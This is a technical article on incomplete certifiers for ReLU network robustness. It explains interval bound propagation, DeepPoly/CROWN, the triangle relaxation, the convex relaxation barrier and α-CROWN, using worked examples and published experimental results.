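# The Convex Relaxation Barrier and the Limits of Incomplete Neural Network Certifiers

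## What do incomplete certifiers compute, and what do they miss?

A neural network certifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's outputs for every input in a given region. The usual statement is robustness, which for an image classifier means giving the same label to every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an accurate classifier wrong. There are too many inputs to test one by one. An image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) note in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that even two allowed values per pixel would give $2^{784}$ images. Searching for a bad input with an attack algorithm is faster, but the algorithm can fail to find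 one that exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight for which a gradient-based attack with ten random restarts found no bad input, but exhaustive search found a perturbed version that the network classified as a two.

Certifiers that scale to larger networks compute with sets of values instead of single inputs. They replace the set of values that the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, usually a convex one called a *convex relaxation*, and check the statement there. If the statement holds on the larger set, it holds for the network. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the failure may occur at a point that the network never produces. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural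 Networks*, used the term "convex relaxation barrier" for the best bound that any method can reach if it relaxes each neuron separately. This bound is generally looser than the true one.

### The query

A ReLU network alternates affine maps with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) = \max(0, v)$, which acts on each coordinate separately. With $L$ hidden layers,

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(k)}x^{(k)} + b^{(k)}\big) \quad (k = 0, \dots, L-1), \qquad f(x^{(0)}) = W^{(L)}x^{(L)} + b^{(L)}.$$

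The matrices $W^{(k)}$ hold the weights, and the vectors $b^{(k)}$ hold the biases. A classifier has one output per class and labels an input with the class whose output is largest.

A robustness query consists of a network, an input $\bar{x}$ with label $c$, and a radius $\varepsilon$. The input region is the box $\mathcal{B}$ of all $x$ with $|x_i - \bar{x}_i| \le \varepsilon$ in every coordinate, and the network is robust on it if

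$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \big(f_c(x) - f_j(x)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } j.$$

So the query concerns the minimum of the difference between two outputs. Merging the subtraction into the last affine layer makes this difference the output of a slightly different network, which can then be bounded directly. This can give a tighter bound than subtracting the ranges of the two outputs. In a small example from Singh and colleagues, their method bounds one output between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the difference is at least −1, so it could still be negative. Bounding the difference directly shows that it is at least 1, which settles the query. From here on, a network has a single output, which the certifier bounds from below and above on a box of inputs.

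*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines a proof method as sound if everything it proves is true, and as complete if it can prove everything that is true. The methods below are all sound, at least in exact arithmetic (Singh and colleagues warn that floating-point rounding makes some certifiers unsound). An incomplete certifier either proves a statement or returns no verdict. It returns no verdict when the statement is false, and also when the statement is true but the certifier's bounds are too loose to prove it.

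Completeness is possible in principle. Ehlers (2017) explains in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that fixing whether each ReLU's input is negative makes the whole network affine and turns the query into a linear program. But $m$ ReLUs allow up to $2^m$ such choices. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output, on any input region that contains an open set. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time certifier is both sound and complete, so people who want fast answers on large networks use relaxations.

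### Interval bound propagation

One very small network is enough to tell the common relaxations apart. It computes the larger of two numbers:

$$\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1,\; 0 \le y \le 1.$$

The function $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$ computes the maximum of $x$ and $y$. If $x$ is larger, the ReLU outputs $x - y$ and the sum is $x$; otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is $y$. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) use this function as their central test case in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. Let $v = x - y$ be the input of the ReLU, $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ its output and $z = y + r$ the output of the network. On the unit square $y$ is never negative, so $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and the function is an ordinary network with two hidden neurons. The true range of $z$ on this square is 0 to 1.

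Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores two numbers per neuron, a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$, and pushes them through the network layer by layer. For an affine layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, Gowal and colleagues work with midpoints and half-widths:

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(l + u), \quad \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(u - l), \qquad \mu' = W\mu + b, \quad \delta' = \lvert W\rvert\,\delta,$$

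where $\lvert W\rvert$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The new bounds are $\mu' - \delta'$ and $\mu' + \delta'$. A ReLU never decreases, so its output lies between $\mathrm{ReLU}(l)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

In the example, $x$ and $y$ both have midpoint ½ and half-width ½. The weights of $v$ are 1 and −1, so its midpoint is ½ − ½ = 0 and its half-width is ½ + ½ = 1. This means $v$ lies between −1 and 1, and the ReLU then gives $r$ between 0 and 1. In the final sum, the midpoints and the half-widths each add up to 1, so IBP returns a range of 0 to 2 for $z$. The true range is 0 to 1, so IBP's lower bound is exact but its upper bound is twice the true maximum.

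On the unit square, $v$ takes every value from −1 to 1, and $r$ and $y$ each take every value from 0 to 1, so IBP's ranges for all three are exact. The bound on the sum is loose because IBP does not account for both terms depending on the same $y$. A total of 2 would need $y = 1$ and $r = 1$ at once, but $r = 1$ occurs only at $x = 1$, $y = 0$.

### DeepPoly and CROWN

Two groups arrived at the same remedy: Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, with a method called CROWN, and Singh and colleagues with one called DeepPoly. Alongside the numbers $l$ and $u$, these methods keep for each neuron a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. An affine layer is linear anyway, so it costs nothing. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign costs nothing either, since it is then the identity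 or the constant zero. Only an *unstable* ReLU, with $l < 0 < u$, needs an approximation:

$$\lambda v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l}, \qquad \lambda = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line extends one of the graph's two straight pieces. DeepPoly and CROWN both set the lower line's slope $\lambda$ to minimize the area between the lines, so $\lambda$ is 0 when $u < -l$ and 1 when $u > -l$. When the areas are equal, DeepPoly uses 0 and CROWN uses 1.

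The certifier bounds the network's output by substituting backwards. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative, repeating this until only the inputs remain. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner.

For the max network $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the chord is $(v + 1)/2$, and

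$$z = y + r \;\le\; y + \frac{x - y + 1}{2} = \frac{x + y + 1}{2} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}.$$

The upper bound reaches 3/2 at $x = y = 1$. For the lower bound, $\lambda = 0$ gives $z \ge y$ and $\lambda = 1$ gives $z \ge x$. Both give the correct lower bound of 0 on the unit square.

Half of the error of IBP has gone, because $y$ now appears in one formula and partly cancels: raising $y$ by one unit lowers the bound on $r$ by half a unit. The other half of the error comes from the chord. At the corner $x = y = 1$ the input of the ReLU is 0 and so is its true output, but the chord permits ½. In general the chord stands highest above the graph at $v = 0$, by

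$$\frac{-l\,u}{u - l}.$$

That gap depends on the pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$, which the certifier must first compute, for instance by the same backward substitution from $v$ to the inputs. If a looser calculation had returned −2 and 2 for $v$, the chord would be $(v + 2)/2$ and the bound on $z$ would be 2, no better than IBP. In a deep network, the slack in one layer widens the pre-activation bounds of the next, which makes the chords there even higher.

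The same pattern occurs with functions other than max. In the example from Singh and colleagues, two inputs $a$ and $b$ range from −1 to 1, and the second layer contains the sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. The true maximum of this sum is 2. Backward substitution gives an upper bound of 3, and plain intervals give 4.

DeepPoly does not always beat IBP. If $v$ ranges from −1 to 2, the area rule selects $\lambda = 1$, and the lower bound on $r$ becomes −1. IBP returns 0, which is correct because a ReLU's output is never negative. One can run both and keep the tighter bound. The choice of slope also affects how large a radius can be certified. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the chord. CROWN certified a radius about a fifth larger on a four-layer MNIST network, and 26 per cent larger on a seven-layer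 network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

### The triangle relaxation

Ehlers had already written down, in 2017, the relaxation that keeps both lower lines:

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge v, \qquad r \le \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l}.$$

The region is a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$ in the plane of $v$ and $r$. It is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$, so no convex constraint on $v$ and $r$ alone can be tighter. The certifier combines the network's affine equations, the input box and the three inequalities that define the triangle for each unstable ReLU into one linear program, then minimises or maximises the output.

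For the max network, the triangle relaxation maximises $y + r$ subject to $v = x - y$, the bounds of the unit square, $r \ge 0$, $r \ge v$ and $r \le (v + 1)/2$. The optimum is at $x = y = 1$, $v = 0$, $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, with value 3/2, the same bound as DeepPoly. The additional inequality doesn't tighten the bound because it limits $r$ from below, and the maximum of $y + r$ depends only on how large $r$ can get. A tighter bound requires a constraint that relates $r$ to $x$ and $y$ individually, since the triangle relates it only to their difference.

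The additional inequality does tighten the bound for another query about the same neuron, which asks how far the larger number exceeds the mean of the two, $w = z - (x + y)/2$. This equals $r - v/2$, or $|x - y|/2$, and its true range on the unit square is 0 to ½. Together, $r \ge 0$ and $r \ge v$ imply $r \ge v/2$, so the linear program gives the exact lower bound, $w \ge 0$. DeepPoly and CROWN use only one of the two inequalities. With $r \ge 0$ they get $w \ge -v/2$, and with $r \ge v$ they get $w \ge v/2$, so the lower bound is −½ in either case. A lower line of slope ½ would also be sound and would give 0, but the area rule never selects it.

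| Method | Range for the maximum | Range for maximum minus mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 to 1 | 0 to ½ |
| IBP | 0 to 2 | −½ to 3/2 |
| DeepPoly / CROWN | 0 to 3/2 | −½ to ½ |
| Triangle | 0 to 3/2 | 0 to ½ |

Every method in the table except IBP can prove that the maximum is at most 1.6, but none of the three relaxations can prove the tighter bound of 1.2, which is also true.

Some certifiers keep only one of a neuron's two lower lines to reduce computation. Singh and colleagues note that with both lines, backward substitution gives a sum with $p$ positive coefficients $2^p$ possible lower bounds, all of them valid. A linear program avoids enumerating these bounds, but it is slow to solve. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on small networks, linear programming took orders of magnitude longer than CROWN, which can handle a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one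 processor core.

### Loose on this network, or on every network?

Suppose a certifier returns 3/2 when the true value is 1. One can attribute the error to the relaxation or to the network. These explanations lead to different theorems, and it is easy to mistake results about one for results about the other.

For a fixed network, the error due to the relaxation is the gap between the certifier's bound and the true minimum or maximum. The barrier of Salman and colleagues concerns this gap. Better engineering can shrink it, but *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that approximating the worst-case output to within a fixed additive error below ¼ is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks four neurons wide that run repeatedly on their own output (with the number of repetitions given in unary). Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time certifier therefore exceeds that error on some of these networks.

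Blaming the network means holding the function fixed and asking whether a different network for it would fare better. Many networks compute the same function, and a relaxation can give a different bound for each. Take the max network and add one neuron:

$$g(x, y) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - y - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)\big).$$

On the unit square, the larger of $x$ and $y$ never exceeds 1, so the outer ReLU doesn't change the function, and $g$ is still the maximum. But it tightens the IBP bounds considerably. IBP, the crudest of the three methods, still bounds the inner sum $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$ between 0 and 2, so it bounds one minus that sum between −1 and 1. The outer ReLU raises the lower bound to 0, and IBP then bounds the output between 0 and 1, which is the exact range.

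The exact bounds for $g$ depend on the constant 1 in its formula, which suits this particular box. If $x$ and $y$ range only from 0 to ½, the true maximum is ½, but IBP returns 1 for $g$ and the triangle relaxation returns ¾, the same as for the network without the additional neuron. The box changes with every test image and every radius, so a network that gives exact bounds on one box is of little use.

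Baader and colleagues therefore ask for exactness everywhere. Let $h$ be a network that computes $f$, and for a relaxation $D$ let $\underline{h}^D(\mathcal{B})$ and $\overline{h}^D(\mathcal{B})$ be the lower and upper bounds that $D$ yields on the box $\mathcal{B}$. The analysis of $h$ with $D$ is *precise* if

$$\underline{h}^D(\mathcal{B}) = \min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{h}^D(\mathcal{B}) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{B}} f(x) \qquad \text{for every box } \mathcal{B} \text{ in the domain of } f.$$

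Whether a network has a precise analysis depends on the relaxation. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) - (x - y)/2$, which computes $|x - y|/2$, has one under the triangle relaxation, because the calculation that gave 0 to ½ on the unit square works on any box, but it does not have one under IBP. The network $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$ has no precise analysis under IBP, DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation, even though the latter two, which are tighter, are exact on some boxes. For instance, if $x$ stays above $y$ throughout the box, the ReLU is stable, and both return the true range of $x$.

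With this definition, the question about networks is whether, for a given function and relaxation, any finite ReLU network computes the function and has a precise analysis. In a weaker version, the network need only approximate the function, and its bounds must lie within a chosen distance of the function's true range, again on every box.

The choice of network matters in practice because training can favor networks with tight bounds. Gowal and colleagues report that IBP bounds can be quite weak on networks in general, but become tight when a network is trained to improve them. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1, they reduced the share of test images without a proof of robustness to 8.05 per cent, from a previous best of 19.32. Training may still fail to find a suitable network, even when a theorem shows that one exists. For the max function, no amount of training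 can produce one, because Baader and colleagues proved that every finite ReLU network that computes it gets an inexact bound from the triangle relaxation on some box.

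## Why can no neuron-by-neuron relaxation beat the triangle bound?

For a fixed network, a large family of certifiers shares the same limit on how tight their bounds can be. Part of the reason is that the triangle is the convex hull of a ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation of that neuron alone can be tighter. Which certifiers the limit covers is less obvious, because some don't use the triangle explicitly and others keep the exact ReLU throughout their calculations. Salman and colleagues fitted them into one framework, proved that the same bound limits them all, and then used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to measure how far that bound is from the exact value.

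### The exact problem and its relaxation

Let $v^{(k)}$ be the vector of pre-activations in layer $k$, meaning the numbers that enter the activation function $\sigma$. Certifying a network means finding

$$p^* = \min\; c^\top x^{(L)} + c_0$$

over all inputs $x^{(0)}$ in the box $\mathcal{B}$, subject to

$$v^{(k)} = W^{(k)}x^{(k)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \sigma\big(v^{(k)}\big), \qquad l^{(k)} \le v^{(k)} \le u^{(k)} \qquad (k = 0, \dots, L-1).$$

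Here $c$ and $c_0$ are the weights and bias of the network's single output. (For an upper bound, one minimizes the negative of the output.) The pre-activation bounds $l^{(k)}$ and $u^{(k)}$ are redundant as long as they are correct, because the other constraints already imply them. Only the equation $x^{(k+1)} = \sigma(v^{(k)})$ is nonlinear, and it makes the problem hard.

Salman and colleagues replace it with a pair of inequalities,

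$$\underline{\sigma}\big(v^{(k)}\big) \;\le\; x^{(k+1)} \;\le\; \overline{\sigma}\big(v^{(k)}\big),$$

where $\underline{\sigma}$ is convex, $\overline{\sigma}$ is concave, and the two enclose $\sigma$ between the pre-activation bounds. The new problem is convex and allows more values, so its minimum is at most $p^*$. The pre-activation bounds now matter a great deal, because the two functions need to enclose $\sigma$ only between them.

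The best choice for $\underline{\sigma}$ is the greatest convex function that stays below $\sigma$, and the best $\overline{\sigma}$ is the smallest concave function that stays above it. For an unstable ReLU, these are $\max(0, v)$ and the chord, which form the triangle. For tanh, the best bounds follow the curve in some places and a straight segment in others. We define $p_{\mathrm{opt}}$ as the minimum with the best choice at every neuron. By construction, no method that encloses each activation separately, with the same pre-activation bounds, can return a tighter bound than $p_{\mathrm{opt}}$.

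The pre-activation bounds come from smaller versions of the same problem. To bound one hidden neuron, a certifier cuts the network off at that neuron, treats its pre-activation as the output, and solves for the minimum and maximum. Working forward from the first layer gives bounds for every neuron. A certifier can solve these smaller problems precisely, or less precisely but faster, and much of the later argument about which certifiers outperform others depends on this choice.

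### Five certifiers as special cases

CROWN, DeepPoly and the other fast certifiers bound each activation with one line above it and one below. At an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the chord. The certifiers differ in the slope of the lower line, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Certifier | Derived from | Slope of the lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's method | dual of a linear program | $u/(u-l)$ |
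| Fast-Lin | linear bounds on the activation | $u/(u-l)$ |
| DeepZ | zonotopes, a class of symmetric polytopes | $u/(u-l)$ |
| CROWN | linear bounds on the activation | 0 or 1, by area |
| DeepPoly | polyhedra combined with intervals | 0 or 1, by area |

A lower line with slope $u/(u-l)$ runs parallel to the chord, so the region between the lines is a parallelogram that contains the triangle. Salman and colleagues report that Fast-Lin and DeepZ give numerically identical bounds, and that CROWN and DeepPoly also match each other. IBP also fits the neuron-by-neuron framework. It restarts the calculation at every layer, treating the previous layer's outputs as if they were free inputs in a box.

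*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) points out that intermediate bounds take much more computation with CROWN's choice of slope than with Fast-Lin's parallel slope. Fast-Lin multiplies by the same slope whether a neuron's coefficient is positive or negative, so a single matrix product serves every neuron in a layer. CROWN's slope depends on the coefficient's sign, which differs from one neuron to the next, so each neuron needs its own product.

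### Why working in the dual does not help

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's method (2018) comes from duality, a standard way to bound an optimization problem. Duality replaces some of the constraints with weighted penalties for violating them. Points that satisfy the constraints incur no penalty, so the optimum of the penalized problem is a valid bound on the original optimum for any choice of weights. The dual problem is to find the weights that give the tightest bound.

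Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) applied this to the exact verification problem, without relaxing the activations at all. Since their starting point is the true network, one might hope for a bound above $p_{\mathrm{opt}}$. The max network from the previous section is small enough to try it by hand. Its output is $z = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ with $v = x - y$, its true maximum on the unit square is 1, and the triangle relaxation gives 3/2. Drop the equation $v = x - y$, let $v$ range freely from −1 to 1, and charge $\mu$ per unit of violation. The dual then maximizes

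$$y + \mathrm{ReLU}(v) + \mu\,(x - y - v) \;=\; \big[\mu x + (1-\mu)\,y\big] + \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mu v\big].$$

For $\mu$ between 0 and 1, the first bracket is largest at $x = y = 1$, where it equals 1. The second bracket equals $\mu$ at $v = -1$, 0 at $v = 0$ and $1 - \mu$ at $v = 1$, so its maximum is at least ½, with equality at $\mu = \tfrac12$. Values of $\mu$ outside that range give totals above 2. The best bound is therefore 3/2, the same as the triangle's, even though the calculation used the exact ReLU.

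At $\mu = \tfrac12$ the second bracket reaches its maximum at both ends of the ReLU's graph, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Their midpoint, $v = 0$, $r = \tfrac12$, is the spurious point where the linear program of the previous section attained 3/2. In general, once the dual variables are fixed, the problem splits into a separate term for each neuron, and each term is a linear function of the neuron's input and output. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, which for the ReLU's graph is the triangle. The dual bound is therefore the same whether we use each neuron's exact graph or its triangle.

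Salman and colleagues prove two theorems that together cover the general case. Let $d_{\mathrm{opt}}$ be the best dual bound for the relaxed problem and $d^*$ the best dual bound for the exact one. Then

$$p_{\mathrm{opt}} \;=\; d_{\mathrm{opt}} \;=\; d^* \;\le\; p^*.$$

The first equation states strong duality, which means that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value. For ReLU networks this is a standard result, because the relaxed problem is a linear program. For curved activations the usual proof needs a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and such a point may not exist. For example, if a neuron has zero weights, bias −1 and loose pre-activation bounds of −1 and 1, its input can only be −1. The triangle allows only one output at that input, so its inequalities cannot all hold strictly. Salman and colleagues avoid this requirement by showing that a small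 shift in the constraints changes the optimum by at most a constant times the size of the shift, which holds whenever the bounding functions have finite slopes.

The second equation comes from applying the convex hull argument to every neuron at once. It holds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and some forms of max pooling, and it generalizes a result that Dvijotham and colleagues proved for ReLU networks.

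Duality also explains why Wong and Kolter's method and Fast-Lin agree. When a certifier substitutes backwards, the coefficient it assigns to a pre-activation is, up to sign, the value of a dual variable. In the max network, the chord $(v+1)/2$ gives $v$ the coefficient ½, which is the optimal $\mu$. In larger networks, a single backward pass gives dual values that are valid but usually not optimal, so the fast certifiers solve the same linear program only approximately.

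### Which methods the result covers

The second equation requires a condition that Salman and colleagues call non-interactivity. Each output of an activation layer must depend on its own group of inputs, and the groups must not overlap. ReLU layers meet this condition because each ReLU has one input. Max pooling, which outputs the largest value in each window of neurons, meets it if the windows don't overlap.

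Under this condition, the graph of a whole layer over a box of pre-activations is the product of its neurons' graphs. The convex hull of a product is the product of the convex hulls, so even the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU layer over that box is just a collection of triangles. Treating several neurons together can help only if the certifier also uses relations among their inputs that the box omits.

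Several kinds of certifier use more than the framework allows. Semidefinite relaxations can represent interactions within a layer, although Salman and colleagues note that the triangle can be tighter when a layer has a single neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes a ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it, which avoids the limit while still handling one neuron at a time. Exact solvers and branch and bound are also outside the framework, as are methods that bound how fast the network's output can change or that certify a randomized version of the network with high probability.

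### How far from the truth is the best relaxation?

The theorems leave open whether the limit matters in practice. If $p_{\mathrm{opt}}$ were usually close to $p^*$, better solvers would be all that anyone needed. Salman and colleagues tested this in 2019 with three certifiers built on the same framework:

- LP-ALL solves linear programs for the bounds of every hidden neuron and then for the output. This is the tightest that the framework allows.
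- LP-LAST takes the hidden neurons' bounds from Wong and Kolter's fast method and solves a linear program only for the output.
- LP-GREEDY uses Wong and Kolter's method throughout.

They compared these with an attack and a solver. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient to search for misclassified inputs, and each success proves that the network is not robust at the input being attacked. The mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver treats the on/off state of each unstable ReLU as a binary variable. It is exact if it finishes, and they gave it a limit of 3,600 seconds.

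In the first experiment, they bounded the robust error, which is the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change within the radius. Attacks give a lower bound on this error, and certifiers give an upper bound. MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and MLP-B has two of 100 each. The prefix on a network's name shows how it was trained: NOR means ordinary training, ADV means training on adversarial examples from PGD, and LPD means training to improve Wong and Kolter's bound. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

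| Network | Radius | PGD (lower bound) | MILP (lower) | MILP (upper) | LP-GREEDY (upper) | LP-ALL (upper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 | 13.48 | 35.11 | 26.41 |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18 | 5.78 | 13.40 | 10.04 |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 71.34 | 61.59 |
| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 30.81 | 67.50 | 60.14 |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 18.32 | 17.24 |
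| LPD-MLP-B | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 59.85 | 66.85 | 60.17 |

For ADV-MLP-B at radius 0.1, the MILP solver proved robustness for all but 34.37 per cent of the images, and LP-ALL for all but 61.59 per cent. So at least 27 per cent of the test images are provably robust, but no method in the framework can prove it. The best of these methods certifies only about 10 percentage points more of the images than the one that needs the least computation.

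The solver often ran out of time on the networks with ordinary or adversarial training, which is why its two columns differ there. The true robust error of ADV-MLP-B at 0.1 could be anywhere between 16.25 and 34.37 per cent, and LP-ALL's excess could be as large as 45 points. A better solver than the 2019 one might narrow that range, but it would not change the LP-ALL column, because the optimal value of a linear program does not depend on the solver used.

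The solver always finished on the LPD networks, which were trained to have tight relaxations, and LP-ALL came close to the exact answer. It gave 17.24 per cent against the exact 14.45 at radius 0.1, and 60.17 against 59.85 at radius 0.3. The near-perfect result at 0.3 comes from a network that misclassifies 39 per cent of the unmodified images, so it is of limited use.

The second experiment measured the largest radius that each method could certify around a given image. Because LP-ALL was so slow, the sample was only ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For LPD networks the ratio was below 1.5, and on CIFAR-10 it was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. PGD may account for some of this gap because it can miss closer adversarial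 examples. But in the first experiment PGD's figures were close to the solver's lower bounds, and the MILP proofs there show that the relaxation causes much of the shortfall.

Most of the 22 CPU-years were spent solving linear programs for the hidden neurons. A network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 linear programs for ten images, which at ten seconds each would take one machine eleven days. The whole study solved about 100 million of them on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, cited that computing time as a reason to look for a faster solver. They write each activation as a mixture $(1-\theta)\,\underline{\sigma} + \theta\,\overline{\sigma}$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, which leaves only simple range constraints and lets them use gradient descent. They prove that the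 reformulated problem has the same global optimum, so their method reaches the same limit with less computation.

### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness. First, the certifier relaxes each layer over a box, as if its pre-activations could take any combination of values within their separate bounds, when they all depend on the same input. Second, the bounds are computed recursively, so the slack in each layer loosens the pre-activation bounds of the next. Third, every unstable neuron adds some error of its own, however good its bounds are.

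Their figures let us roughly separate these effects. ADV-MLP-A has a single hidden layer, whose pre-activations are affine functions of the input, so even plain interval arithmetic gives their exact ranges over the input box and the recursion contributes nothing. LP-ALL still leaves 60.14 per cent of the images unproved, against at most 30.81 per cent for the MILP solver, a gap of at least 29 points even with exact pre-activation bounds.

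Tighter bounds on the hidden neurons evidently help in deep networks. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, the mean certified radius was 0.0208 with LP-GREEDY, 0.0220 with LP-LAST and 0.0285 with LP-ALL. Solving the last linear program exactly increased the radius by about 6 per cent, and tightening the bounds of the hidden neurons increased it by a further 30 per cent. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, LP-ALL and LP-LAST certified the same radius, 0.0438, although the binary search for the radius had a tolerance of 5 per cent of the LP-GREEDY value and could have missed small differences. PGD's radius for the nine-layer network was 0.129, more than four times the radius LP-ALL certified.

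### What optimizing the intermediate bounds can improve

LP-ALL is too slow for routine use, so certifiers usually compute the intermediate bounds with a faster method and then hold them fixed. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) improves these bounds without solving linear programs. Its method, now known as α-CROWN, runs CROWN's backward substitution but treats the slope $\alpha$ of each lower line as an adjustable parameter. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so the certifier can follow the gradient towards a tighter bound and stop at any step. This runs on graphics processors and is ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

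With fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give exactly the value of the linear program, because the slopes act as its dual variables. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version of this equality that also covers the case splits of branch and bound. The quantity $w = r - v/2$ from the previous section is a simple example. With a lower line of slope $\alpha$, backward substitution gives $w \ge -\lvert \alpha - \tfrac12 \rvert$ on the unit square, so changing $\alpha$ from CROWN's 0 or 1 to ½ recovers the triangle's bound of 0.

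Xu and colleagues also claim that their bounds can be tighter than a linear program's, despite the theorems above. This is possible because the intermediate bounds also depend on slopes, which gradient ascent can improve at the same time. A linear program cannot do this because the chord's slope contains $l$ and $u$. Making them variables would put products of variables into the constraints, and the program would no longer be linear.

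A second ReLU on top of $w$ makes the difference visible. Let $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(w)$ and let the network's output be $s - w$. Since $w$ is never negative, $s$ equals $w$ and the output is always 0. CROWN bounds $w$ between −½ and ½, so it treats the second ReLU as unstable and uses the chord $s \le (w + \tfrac12)/2$. The upper bounds on the output are then:

| Method | Upper bound on $s - w$ |
|---|---|
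| CROWN | ½ |
| Linear program with CROWN's bounds on $w$ | ¼ |
| α-CROWN, slopes for the output only | ¼ |
| α-CROWN, slopes for $w$ as well | 0 |
| LP-ALL | 0 |

The linear program's constraints imply $w \ge 0$, but its chord still starts at $w = -\tfrac12$ and allows $s = \tfrac14$ at $w = 0$. When α-CROWN improves the slope used for $w$, the lower bound of $w$ rises to 0, the second ReLU becomes stable, and the error disappears. LP-ALL gets the same result by first solving a linear program to bound $w$.

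α-CROWN can beat a linear program whose intermediate bounds are fixed and loose, but it can't beat LP-ALL. The proof is by induction on the layers. LP-ALL's bounds are exact in the first hidden layer. Suppose they are at least as tight as α-CROWN's up to some layer. A narrower interval gives a triangle that lies inside the wider interval's triangle, so LP-ALL's linear program for a neuron in the next layer allows no more values than a second program built on α-CROWN's bounds would. α-CROWN's bound for that neuron, whatever its slopes, is no tighter than the optimum of that second program. LP-ALL's bound is therefore at least as tight in the next layer too and, by induction, at the output.

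Read closely, the published comparisons fit this reading. Xu and colleagues plot α-CROWN's bounds becoming tighter than those of a linear program built on unoptimized intermediate bounds, but a new linear program built on α-CROWN's improved intermediate bounds is slightly tighter than α-CROWN. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) says α-CROWN can outperform a "typical LP verifier" when it optimizes intermediate bounds jointly, whereas a typical LP verifier keeps those bounds fixed.

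*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) goes further and states that α-CROWN matches the barrier. That holds if α-CROWN finds the best slopes for every hidden neuron separately, but in practice it falls short. The joint problem is not convex, so gradient ascent may stop before reaching the best slopes. The problem is also large. Wang and colleagues count on the order of $L^2d^2$ slopes for a network with $L$ layers of $d$ neurons. They cut this to $L^2d$ by sharing slopes among the neurons of a layer, which can only loosen the bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states that optimizing all intermediate bounds during branch and bound takes a prohibitive amount of computation, because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude.

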